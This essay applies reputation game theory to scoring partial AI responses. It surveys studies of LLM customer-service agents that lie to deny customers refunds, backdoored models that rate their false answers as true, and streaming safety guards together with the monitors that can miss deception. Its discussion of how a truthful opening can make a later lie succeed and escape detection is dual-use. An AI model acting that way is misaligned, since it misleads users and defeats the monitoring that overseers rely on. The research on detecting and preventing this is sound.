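The tokens saved could be used to write more openings. Suppose a full solution takes 12,200 tokens, about the average for the smallest model on AIME 2024, and one opening in four is sound. Writing four openings and finishing the sound one takes about 13,700 tokens and has a 60% chance of success, which works out to 22,900 tokens per right answer. Finishing a flawed opening takes 11,700 more tokens and has a 20% chance, or 58,400 per right answer. Discarding the flawed openings is clearly better if the grader can identify them.

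If training raised the chance of success from a flawed opening to 50%, finishing flawed openings would take about 23,400 tokens per right answer. Discarding them to look for sound ones would then save almost no tokens, even with a perfect grader.

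## Truthful openings that make a later falsehood succeed

A model that starts badly can sometimes recover. Conversely, an opening that contains only true statements can make a later falsehood more harmful, because the reader has come to trust the speaker.

Suppose a traveller asks a ticket-selling chatbot about a journey, and the reply begins "The train leaves at 9.40. It goes from platform 4. The cheaper ticket is". The traveller can check the first two statements on the station board. An honest chatbot then names the cheaper of two tickets, while a deceptive one that earns commission on the more expensive ticket names that one. The two openings are identical, so any scorer given only the text so far must give them the same score.

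### Friend or enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the model, as Best and Quigley (2016) describe it in *Honestly Dishonest*, a sender gives a receiver information a fixed number of times. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy can say "trust me" as easily as a friend can, so the receiver has to judge the sender by their record.

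An enemy who lies at once may never be believed again. Telling the truth first gives up any gain from an immediate lie but keeps the chance to mislead the receiver later, when more may be at stake. Sobel describes the later lie as cashing in on a reputation.

How much trust the early truth earns depends on what the receiver expects of enemies. Suppose that friends always tell the truth, and that the receiver thinks an enemy makes each opening statement truthfully with probability h. If the receiver's trust, meaning the probability that the sender is a friend, starts at p, then after n true statements Bayes' rule gives

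trust = p / ( p + (1 − p) · hⁿ )

Imagine two travellers who both start at even odds. The trusting traveller thinks deceptive chatbots open truthfully half the time, so h is 0.5. The wary traveller knows deceptive chatbots always open truthfully, so h is 1.

| True statements so far | Trusting traveller | Wary traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Both travellers read the same words and were equally suspicious at first. The wary traveller learned nothing about the chatbot from the two true statements, because a deceptive chatbot would have made them too.

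Suppose that following correct advice is worth £10 more to the traveller than looking up the fares, and that following false advice costs £30. If p is the traveller's trust in the advice, following it is worthwhile when 10p − 30(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must be above 0.75. The wary traveller looks up the fares. The trusting traveller, whose trust is 0.8, buys the ticket and expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or £2. If half of all chatbots are deceptive and always open truthfully, the true average is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30, a loss of £10.

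The opening gains the trusting traveller's confidence only because the station board confirms it. A traveller who judged by plausibility alone would trust a believable false departure time just as much.

Honest speakers also make mistakes, so a false statement doesn't prove that a speaker is deceptive. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, and concluded that opportunists can then mislead the public repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Suppose the trusting traveller assumes that honest chatbots are wrong one time in ten. Two true statements then raise trust to 0.76, and one false statement lowers it to 0.39. If honest chatbots never erred, the false statement would have lowered it to zero. Three more true statements raise it from 0.39 to 0.79.

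### When the truth stops

In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) analyze a related game that shows when an opportunist stops behaving well. In each of five rounds, a board hires one of two candidates. The safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. The risky candidate is worth 1 if they behave well and nothing if they behave badly. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the risky candidate is loyal and will always behave well. Otherwise, the candidate is an opportunist, who earns 2 extra points in each round they are hired but gives up 1 point by behaving well.

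In a single round, an opportunist would behave badly. The risky candidate would be worth only 1/3 to the board on average, so the board would hire the safe one. Over five rounds, Salonen and Wiberg find an equilibrium, meaning that everyone does the best they can given how the others behave.

| Round | Board's belief that the candidate is loyal | Board hires | Opportunist behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|
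| 1 to 3 | 1/3 | Risky candidate | Always |
| 4 | 1/3 | Risky candidate | Half the time |
| 5, after good behaviour in round 4 | 1/2 | Either, with equal chances | Never |
| 5, after bad behaviour in round 4 | 0 | Safe candidate | Never |

The payoffs explain the timing. An opportunist who is still in favour after round 3 can expect 4 points from the last two rounds, compared with 2 after being exposed. Behaving well in round 3 therefore gives 2 + 4 = 6 points, and behaving badly gives 3 + 2 = 5. In round 4, both choices give 4 points, so the opportunist can choose at random. In round 5, the opportunist has no reason to protect its reputation because no rounds follow.

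The board's belief doesn't rise in the first three rounds, because loyal candidates and opportunists behave identically. The board hires the risky candidate anyway, since it can count on good behaviour for now. A scorer that predicted whether the next action would be good could be right three times in a row without giving any warning about the last round.

Without a known last round, a self-interested sender may never cash in. In Best and Quigley's example, a construction firm reports on its projects to a succession of mayors. One project in three is good for the city, but the firm earns 1 from every project that a mayor approves. If the firm passes off a bad project as good, it earns 1 immediately and no later mayor believes its reports. If it is honest, it earns an average of 1/3 on each later project. Let δ be the weight the firm gives to each project relative to the one before. Honesty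 pays if

δ / ( 3(1 − δ) ) > 1

which means δ above 0.75. The future has to count for more than three further projects. A single response has a last sentence, so any such restraint has to come from outside it, for instance from the prospect of another conversation or an audit.

Sobel's model assumes that friends tell the truth. Morris (1997) showed that a friend who wants to be believed later may have a reason to lie. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but whose honest recommendation on one issue matches that of many racists. Giving it would improve the current decision but make the policy maker more suspicious of the scientist's future advice. The scientist might therefore lie now for the policy maker's own good. In Morris's main model, where bad advisers all favour the same kind of decision, advice carries no information if the current decision matters too little. An opening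 on a trivial matter may therefore be weak evidence of good intentions even when enemies don't always open truthfully.

### People who had seen no lies

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, had people play a game much like Sobel's for 20 periods, one of which counted for more than the rest. In each period, the sender told the receiver about the state of the world, and the receiver made a decision and then learned whether the sender had lied. Some senders were computers that always told the truth, and the others were people who wanted the receiver to decide wrongly.

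In the published version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) report that about a quarter of the time, human senders told the truth until the key period and then lied in it. This tactic earned senders more on average than any other tactic observed. Most receivers who had seen no lie before the key period were not cautious when it arrived.

These results fit a model in which three-quarters of the participants reason coarsely, but not the kind of equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg calculate. A coarse reasoner has a rough idea of how often deceivers lie overall, but doesn't account for them saving the lie for when it matters most. The trusting traveller makes the same error by assuming that a deceptive chatbot is as likely to lie about the platform as about anything else.

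### AI agents with a reason to mislead

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) puts language models in a similar position. Each model acts as a customer-service agent for a company that would rather not give a customer something they are owed, such as a refund to their card. In one of the eight kinds of case, the company instead seeks a payment that the customer doesn't owe. The customer is in the right in 64 of the benchmark's 112 cases. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The results count only the cases where it answers correctly, so ignorance can't explain a later denial.

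The model then talks to a customer played by GPT-4o mini, whose trust starts at 0.20, 0.50 or 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the model has a private business incentive but isn't told to lie. In another, it is explicitly told to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. A lie normally counts as successful if the customer doesn't detect it and doesn't receive what the company owes.

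With the incentive alone, the 18 models lied in 24% to 25% of cases on average, whatever the customer's starting trust. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases. The table covers the 11 models that lied often enough to compare their lies.

| Instructions to the model | Customer's starting trust | Cases with a lie | Lies that succeeded | Lies the customer detected |
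|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only | 0.20 | about 38% | 18% | 72% |
| Incentive only | 0.85 | about 38% | 58% | 32% |
| Told to lie | 0.20 | about 91% | 5% | 95% |
| Told to lie | 0.85 | about 91% | 43% | 57% |

With the incentive alone, successful lies would rise from roughly 7 in every 100 cases to 22, although the models lied no more often.

The simulated customer was instructed to check less when it trusts more, so the direction of this effect was built into the test, and its size doesn't show how much trust affects real customers. The steady rate of lying is more informative because it gives no sign that the models saved their lies for customers who would believe them, as Sobel's enemy would. But the models never saw the trust score and could only have guessed it from the customer's messages.

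An agent can earn trust in the simulation because the customer remembers earlier cases and adjusts its trust after each one. When trust is at 0.50, detecting a lie lowers it by 0.325, while a case in which the agent mentions what the company owes can raise it by 0.06. Under the same rule, seven such cases in a row would raise trust from 0.50 to 0.85. An agent could therefore build trust through early honesty and exploit it later, but comparing customers by their starting trust doesn't test whether any model did so.

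*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) examined single answers. The researchers asked models to report how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it, which the researchers call commitment. Annotators then read two deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing these reports. In 78% of comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher commitment.

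The answers differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that commitment itself persuaded anyone. The annotators also chose between two complete answers and might not have followed either in practice. Still, the result suggests that a false answer can gain credibility from how it reads, even without true statements before it.

Most of the evidence concerns conversations, repeated games and the initial trust of people or simulated customers. None of these experiments tests whether a truthful opening makes a later falsehood in the same response more convincing. The effect could be weaker within a single response, because a reader often has no chance to check one sentence before reading the next and can finish the whole response before acting on it.

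### What the listener ends up believing

If a true opening can help a lie succeed, counting false statements is a poor measure of deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, instead measure how far a conversation moves a listener's beliefs away from the truth. They list the facts that matter to the listener and have a language model estimate the listener's belief in each, from 0 to 1. The score, which they call belief misalignment, is

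( total error in beliefs at the end − total error in beliefs at the start ) / number of statements by the speaker

Belief misalignment was tested on conversations between models about a house viewing, nutrition, a charity donation and the division of a set of items. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for the share of false statements and 0.74 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction.

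A truthful opening can nevertheless prevent this measure from detecting a lie. Suppose the ticket conversation involves three facts: the departure time, the platform and which ticket is cheaper. The traveller initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the truth about each, and believes everything the chatbot writes.

| Point in the conversation | Belief in the truth about the time, platform and ticket | Total error |
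|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After the two true statements | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the lie about the ticket | 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 |

The total error falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the score over three statements is −0.17, meaning the conversation left the traveller better informed. If the chatbot had told only the lie, the error would have risen from 1.5 to 2.0 and the score would have been +0.5. Including the truthful opening in the score makes the deception look harmless, even though that opening may be why the lie succeeded.

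The problem comes from giving every fact the same weight. If the ticket counts five times as much as either of the other facts, the total error rises from 3.5 to 5, and the score is again +0.5. Choosing such weights requires knowing which fact the listener will act on.

Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a penalty in training. On the house-viewing task, average belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.11 for a model trained this way and 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version. The average task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though both varied a great deal between conversations. If the measure weights all beliefs equally, such training could also reward a model for surrounding one important lie with true statements about minor matters.

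### Three scores for the same opening

In the ticket example, the usual ways to score a prefix rank two openings differently. The truthful opening is more accurate than one that gives a false departure time but the right platform. After the false opening, though, the trusting traveller sees the correct time on the station board, loses trust in the chatbot and looks up the fares.

| Score | Truthful opening | Opening with a false time |
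|---|---|---|
| Share of statements that are true | 100% | 50% |
| Average result if an honest model finishes | +£10 | £0 |
| Average result if the deceptive model finishes | −£30 | £0 |

A judge who sees only the text so far prefers the truthful opening. Averaging scores over an honest model's continuations also favours it, but this misses the danger because those continuations contain no lies about tickets. A developer could easily make this mistake by using a trusted model to write the continuations for an untrusted one. Averaging over the deceptive model's own continuations ranks the truthful opening last, because a traveller given the false time would have checked the fares.

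The average result depends on the reader's beliefs as well as the continuation policy. The wary traveller looks up the fares after either opening, so both openings average zero in every case. A reward that depends on what people do with a response can't be calculated from the words alone.

A monitor may not know which chatbot it is watching. If the chatbot has probability h of being honest, the truthful opening is worth 40h − 30 pounds with the trusting traveller, which is positive only when h is above 0.75. If both chatbots always begin this way, reading the opening doesn't help the monitor estimate h. The monitor needs other information, such as the chatbot's past conversations, its incentives or its internal state.

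In a small test with two models and 16 scenarios, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* measured how strongly each model's internal state favoured "yes" over "no" on whether the customer was entitled. The readings under honest and deceptive instructions were similar at the customer's question but differed at the first token of the answer, when the model was about to tell the truth or lie. A monitor using this signal might therefore get no warning during a truthful opening, although another signal could reveal earlier that the model had been told to deceive.

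Another option is to ask the model whether it believes its answer. Asad and colleagues treated low reported belief as a sign of deception, in tests where nobody had asked for false content. With Qwen3-32B, this method ranked a deceptive answer as more suspicious than a non-deceptive one 88% of the time on one set of questions and 86% on another. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 72% and 83%. The models were asked about answers that already contained the deception, so this doesn't show that the method would work partway through an answer.

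Reported belief can also fail on complete answers. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their false answers, on average, 84% and 87% likely to be true. For one of them, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, reported belief distinguished false answers from true ones no better than chance.

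## Judging a response while it is being read

People often read a chatbot's response while the model is still writing it. Many companies run a second model, called a guard, to check the text for harmful content. If the guard checks only finished responses, the company must either show the text immediately and risk people reading something harmful before the guard flags it, or make everyone wait for the whole response. A streaming guard scores each prefix as it appears and can stop the response partway through.

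An unfinished mathematics solution matters mainly for the ending it leads to, but when someone reads a response as it is being written, the unfinished text is also a message they have already received.

### Two rules for stopping a response

Suppose a patient who has just had a cataract operation asks a clinic's chatbot why bright light is uncomfortable. The response begins with a true statement: "Some sensitivity to light is normal while your eyes adjust to the new lenses." The next sentence might give good advice, such as "Ring us the same day if the eye becomes very painful", or bad advice, such as "Severe pain is normal too, so there is no need to ring us".

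A guard that uses boundary detection flags a response once its text has become harmful, while one that uses forecasting flags it once the likely continuations are harmful. If 12 of 16 continuations sampled after the first sentence describe severe pain as normal, the forecast is 0.75, and a forecasting guard with a threshold of 0.5 stops the response there. A boundary guard lets that sentence pass and stops the response only if the bad advice appears. If the chatbot almost always went on to give the good advice, both guards would let the sentence pass.

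### Finding the token where the harm begins

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a boundary guard that Alibaba's Qwen team built. To train it, the team needed to know where each harmful response became harmful, and people seldom agree on the exact token. The team therefore checked every prefix against two conditions. First, several language models continued the prefix, and a guard for complete responses had to find at least 85% of the completed responses harmful or borderline. Second, a large language model had to find the prefix itself harmful, without predicting what would follow. The first token to meet both conditions became the boundary. The team labeled that token and all later ones harmful, and all earlier ones safe.

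Boundary detection also uses sampled continuations, but harmful continuations alone aren't enough to label a prefix unsafe. The Qwen team added the second test because models sometimes continue harmless text in harmful ways. Even if all 16 continuations in the eye example were harmful, the sentence about light would still count as safe.

In use, the guard flags a response only after two harmful tokens in a row. The team tested it on 813 harmful responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time.

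### Forecasting from sampled endings

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built a forecasting guard called StreamGuard. It scores a prefix by its value, measuring the harm of each completed response instead of its reward. To estimate this value, they had four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B) each write four continuations of the prefix. The Qwen team's guard for complete responses scored the 16 completed responses from 0 to 1, and the mean score became the prefix's training target. The exception was the last token of a response, where the target was the response's own label.

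Kavumba and colleagues reject the simpler method of copying the final label onto every prefix, because it would mark openings such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they began a harmful response. Yang and Klein used copied labels for steering. These labels are right on average only if the training responses are a fair sample of what the model writes, but developers often add extra harmful responses to a guard's training data. Suppose a chatbot starts every answer to a certain question with "The", and one answer in 100 is harmful. If half the answers in the training data are harmful, a guard trained on copied labels would give "The" a score of 0.5, when the correct forecast is 0.01.

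A guard can also learn to judge the prompt instead of the response. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this in the first version of their streaming guard. About 98% of the harmful responses in its training data were harmful from the first token. They tested it on 332 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed harmless. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless one. Its first flag on the harmful responses typically came 40 tokens before the harm began, which would have looked like excellent forecasting if the test had included only harmful responses.

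### What the forecasts achieved

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 harmful responses. They counted a stop as timely if it came by the end of the marked sentence. They measured false alarms on the harmless responses in XSTest-Resp, which share much of their vocabulary with dangerous requests. Both guards in the table have 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard-Stream runs in strict mode, which treats borderline text as harmful.

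| Guard | Stopped in time | Stopped late | Never stopped | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard stopped about 22 more of the 813 responses in time and missed about 24 fewer, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Among smaller guards, a StreamGuard model with 3 billion parameters stopped more responses in time than a Qwen guard with 4 billion (92.4% against 91.0%), but it also flagged more harmless ones (6.0% against 4.9%).

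The test shows little about how far ahead StreamGuard can forecast harm. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence was the first one, so there was hardly any harmless text to forecast from. The test also counted a stop before the harm appeared the same as a stop in the middle of it. The two guards were built on different models and trained on different data, so the improvement may not come from forecasting.

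Changing only the forecasts is a better test of the idea. Kavumba and colleagues did this by replacing the average of the continuations' scores with another summary of them, or by having a single model write the continuations.

| Training target | Stopped in time | Never stopped | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, four models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median, four models | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
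| Highest score, four models | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score, four models | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Using the highest score judges a prefix by its worst sampled ending. If only one of the 16 continuations in the eye example were harmful, the average would be 0.06 but the highest score would be 1. The resulting guard caught more harmful responses but also flagged 50% more harmless ones. Using the lowest score caught fewer harmful responses and flagged fewer harmless ones.

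The rate of timely stops was 93.8% when Llama wrote the continuations and 85.9% when Qwen did. The difference in false alarms was within the variation between training runs. Kavumba and colleagues warn that a model that refuses too readily makes prefixes look safer than they are.

The chatbot a reader is using may behave differently from all four of StreamGuard's models. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven models. At least one model answered harmfully on 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so on only 18. A company that wants to know how its own chatbot will continue a response would do better to sample from that chatbot.

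### How much of a response a guard needs

The streaming content monitor, which Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Judgment to Interference*, combines elements of both rules. A language model labelled each sentence in the training responses as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then marked only content words, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful, and not words like "the". During training, the monitor also had to classify the whole response, and its token labels had to be consistent with that classification. This was meant to help it anticipate the rest of a response.

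The monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens. Its macro F1, an average of its accuracy scores for harmful and harmless responses, was above 0.95, about the same as for models that read the full response. On average, it needed the first 18% of a harmful response to detect it. It caught about half of these responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. But harmful responses in the dataset averaged about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, or several sentences that a reader could already have seen.

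Raising k makes the monitor more cautious about stopping a response. The share of its stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses it caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer service.

Guards trained only on complete responses did badly when they had to judge every prefix. One with 7 billion parameters flagged 7% of harmless responses when it read them whole, but 37% when it judged them token by token. The monitor of the same size flagged about 2%. Judging every token is difficult partly because it gives a guard many chances to make a mistake. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless response of 400 tokens would trigger at least one 33% of the time.

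Mishra and colleagues instead tested such guards at fixed points in a response. With only the first 30% of the response, the guards reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response score on a measure of detecting rare harmful responses. So early text can be useful even to a guard that never trained on fragments, but using its scores to make a decision at every token requires more care.

### Stopping a response for words it never contained

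A forecasting guard may stop a response in which every word so far is acceptable, penalising it for words it never contained. The user can't show that the guard was wrong, because nobody sees the rest. Even if the guard's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, 40% of the responses it stopped at a harm probability of exactly 0.6 would have ended harmlessly.

The objection is stronger the earlier the guard acts. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the model's internal state after a single token to estimate whether the finished response will be harmful. A user whose answer was stopped there would have seen at most one word. An early guard may also flag responses to the people who most need help. *AERIC* (2026) notes that monitors that look only for hazard too often flag emotionally intense but appropriate assistance.

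Even accurate predictions can lead to harmful interventions. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examined systems that interrupt AI agents when they seem likely to fail. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single interruption often made an agent abandon a correct answer. Stopping a chatbot is a different intervention, but it can also prevent a good result that was about to appear.

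The objection to waiting for proof is that it exposes the reader to harmful text. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this about their own proposal: "Monitoring trades rejection for exposure." Lenin and colleagues likewise point out that whenever their guard catches a harmful response, the model has already produced the text between the start of the harm and the stop.

The strength of this reply depends on what the reader would see before a later stop. In the eye example, where the forecast is 0.75, suppose that a harmless ending is worth 4 points to the patient, and that the patient loses 2 points by glimpsing the bad advice before a boundary guard removes it. Stopping now loses 0.25 × 4 = 1 point on average and waiting loses 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points, so stopping is better. If the patient never saw the bad advice, waiting would lose nothing and be the better choice. StreamGuard's forecast doesn't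 include this difference, because it averages over finished responses, as if no guard could step in later.

A company can prevent much of the exposure by holding text back. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases each sentence only after a guard has checked it. The chatbot writes the next sentence during the check, so the main delay comes before the first sentence appears. Across five sets of tests, the guard detected 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. Holding text back makes boundary detection more attractive, since the reader need not see the sentence that crosses the boundary. It helps less when harm builds up over several sentences that each look acceptable.

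A false alarm also does less harm if the software rewrites the text instead of ending the response, so rewriting is much easier to defend than refusal when a guard is forecasting. The Qwen team tested a system that holds back 40 tokens, deletes text that their guard flags and lets the chatbot try again up to five times. The share of safe responses from a small model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

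### Harm already done and harm still to come

Once someone has read the opening, its expected harm has the same two parts as its expected reward:

expected total harm = harm done so far + expected further harm

The second part can be negative, because later text may undo some of the harm. Suppose we count 10 points of harm for each patient left believing that severe pain is normal, and none for a patient who hears nothing about pain and would call the clinic anyway.

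One response begins with the true sentence about light, and the chatbot then gives the bad advice one time in five. Another begins "Severe pain is normal, so there is no need to ring us", and the chatbot always corrects this in the next sentence. But only 80% of patients read and believe the correction before acting.

| Opening | Harm so far | Expected further harm | Total if the response continues | Total if it stops here |
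|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sentence about light | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| False sentence about pain | 10 | −8 | 2 | 10 |

The two openings have the same expected total harm, but stopping the first response prevents harm, while stopping the second prevents the correction. A guard that uses only a single score for total harm can't distinguish the two cases. A boundary guard would stop only the second response, which is a mistake unless the software also shows its own correction.

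If the harm so far is D and a share s of readers receive and accept a correction in time, the remaining harm is D(1 − s). A judge that reads only the finished response may treat the correction as undoing all the harm, which assumes that s is 1. In the example, that judge would give the second opening a harm score of 0 instead of 2.

Some readers will not wait for the full response. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated patient says something like "okay, thanks" immediately after a reassuring first sentence about light sensitivity, before the chatbot has explained when to seek help. If such a patient takes the reassurance to cover severe pain too, the opening does harm even though it is true. Stopping the response after that sentence would leave every patient with only the reassurance. Truthful early text can also increase the expected harm from the rest of the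 response, since a patient who has come to trust the chatbot is more likely to follow bad advice.

Harm already done matters to the decision to stop only to the extent that later text can undo it. It matters more in training, where a reward that counts this harm would favour getting the first sentence right.
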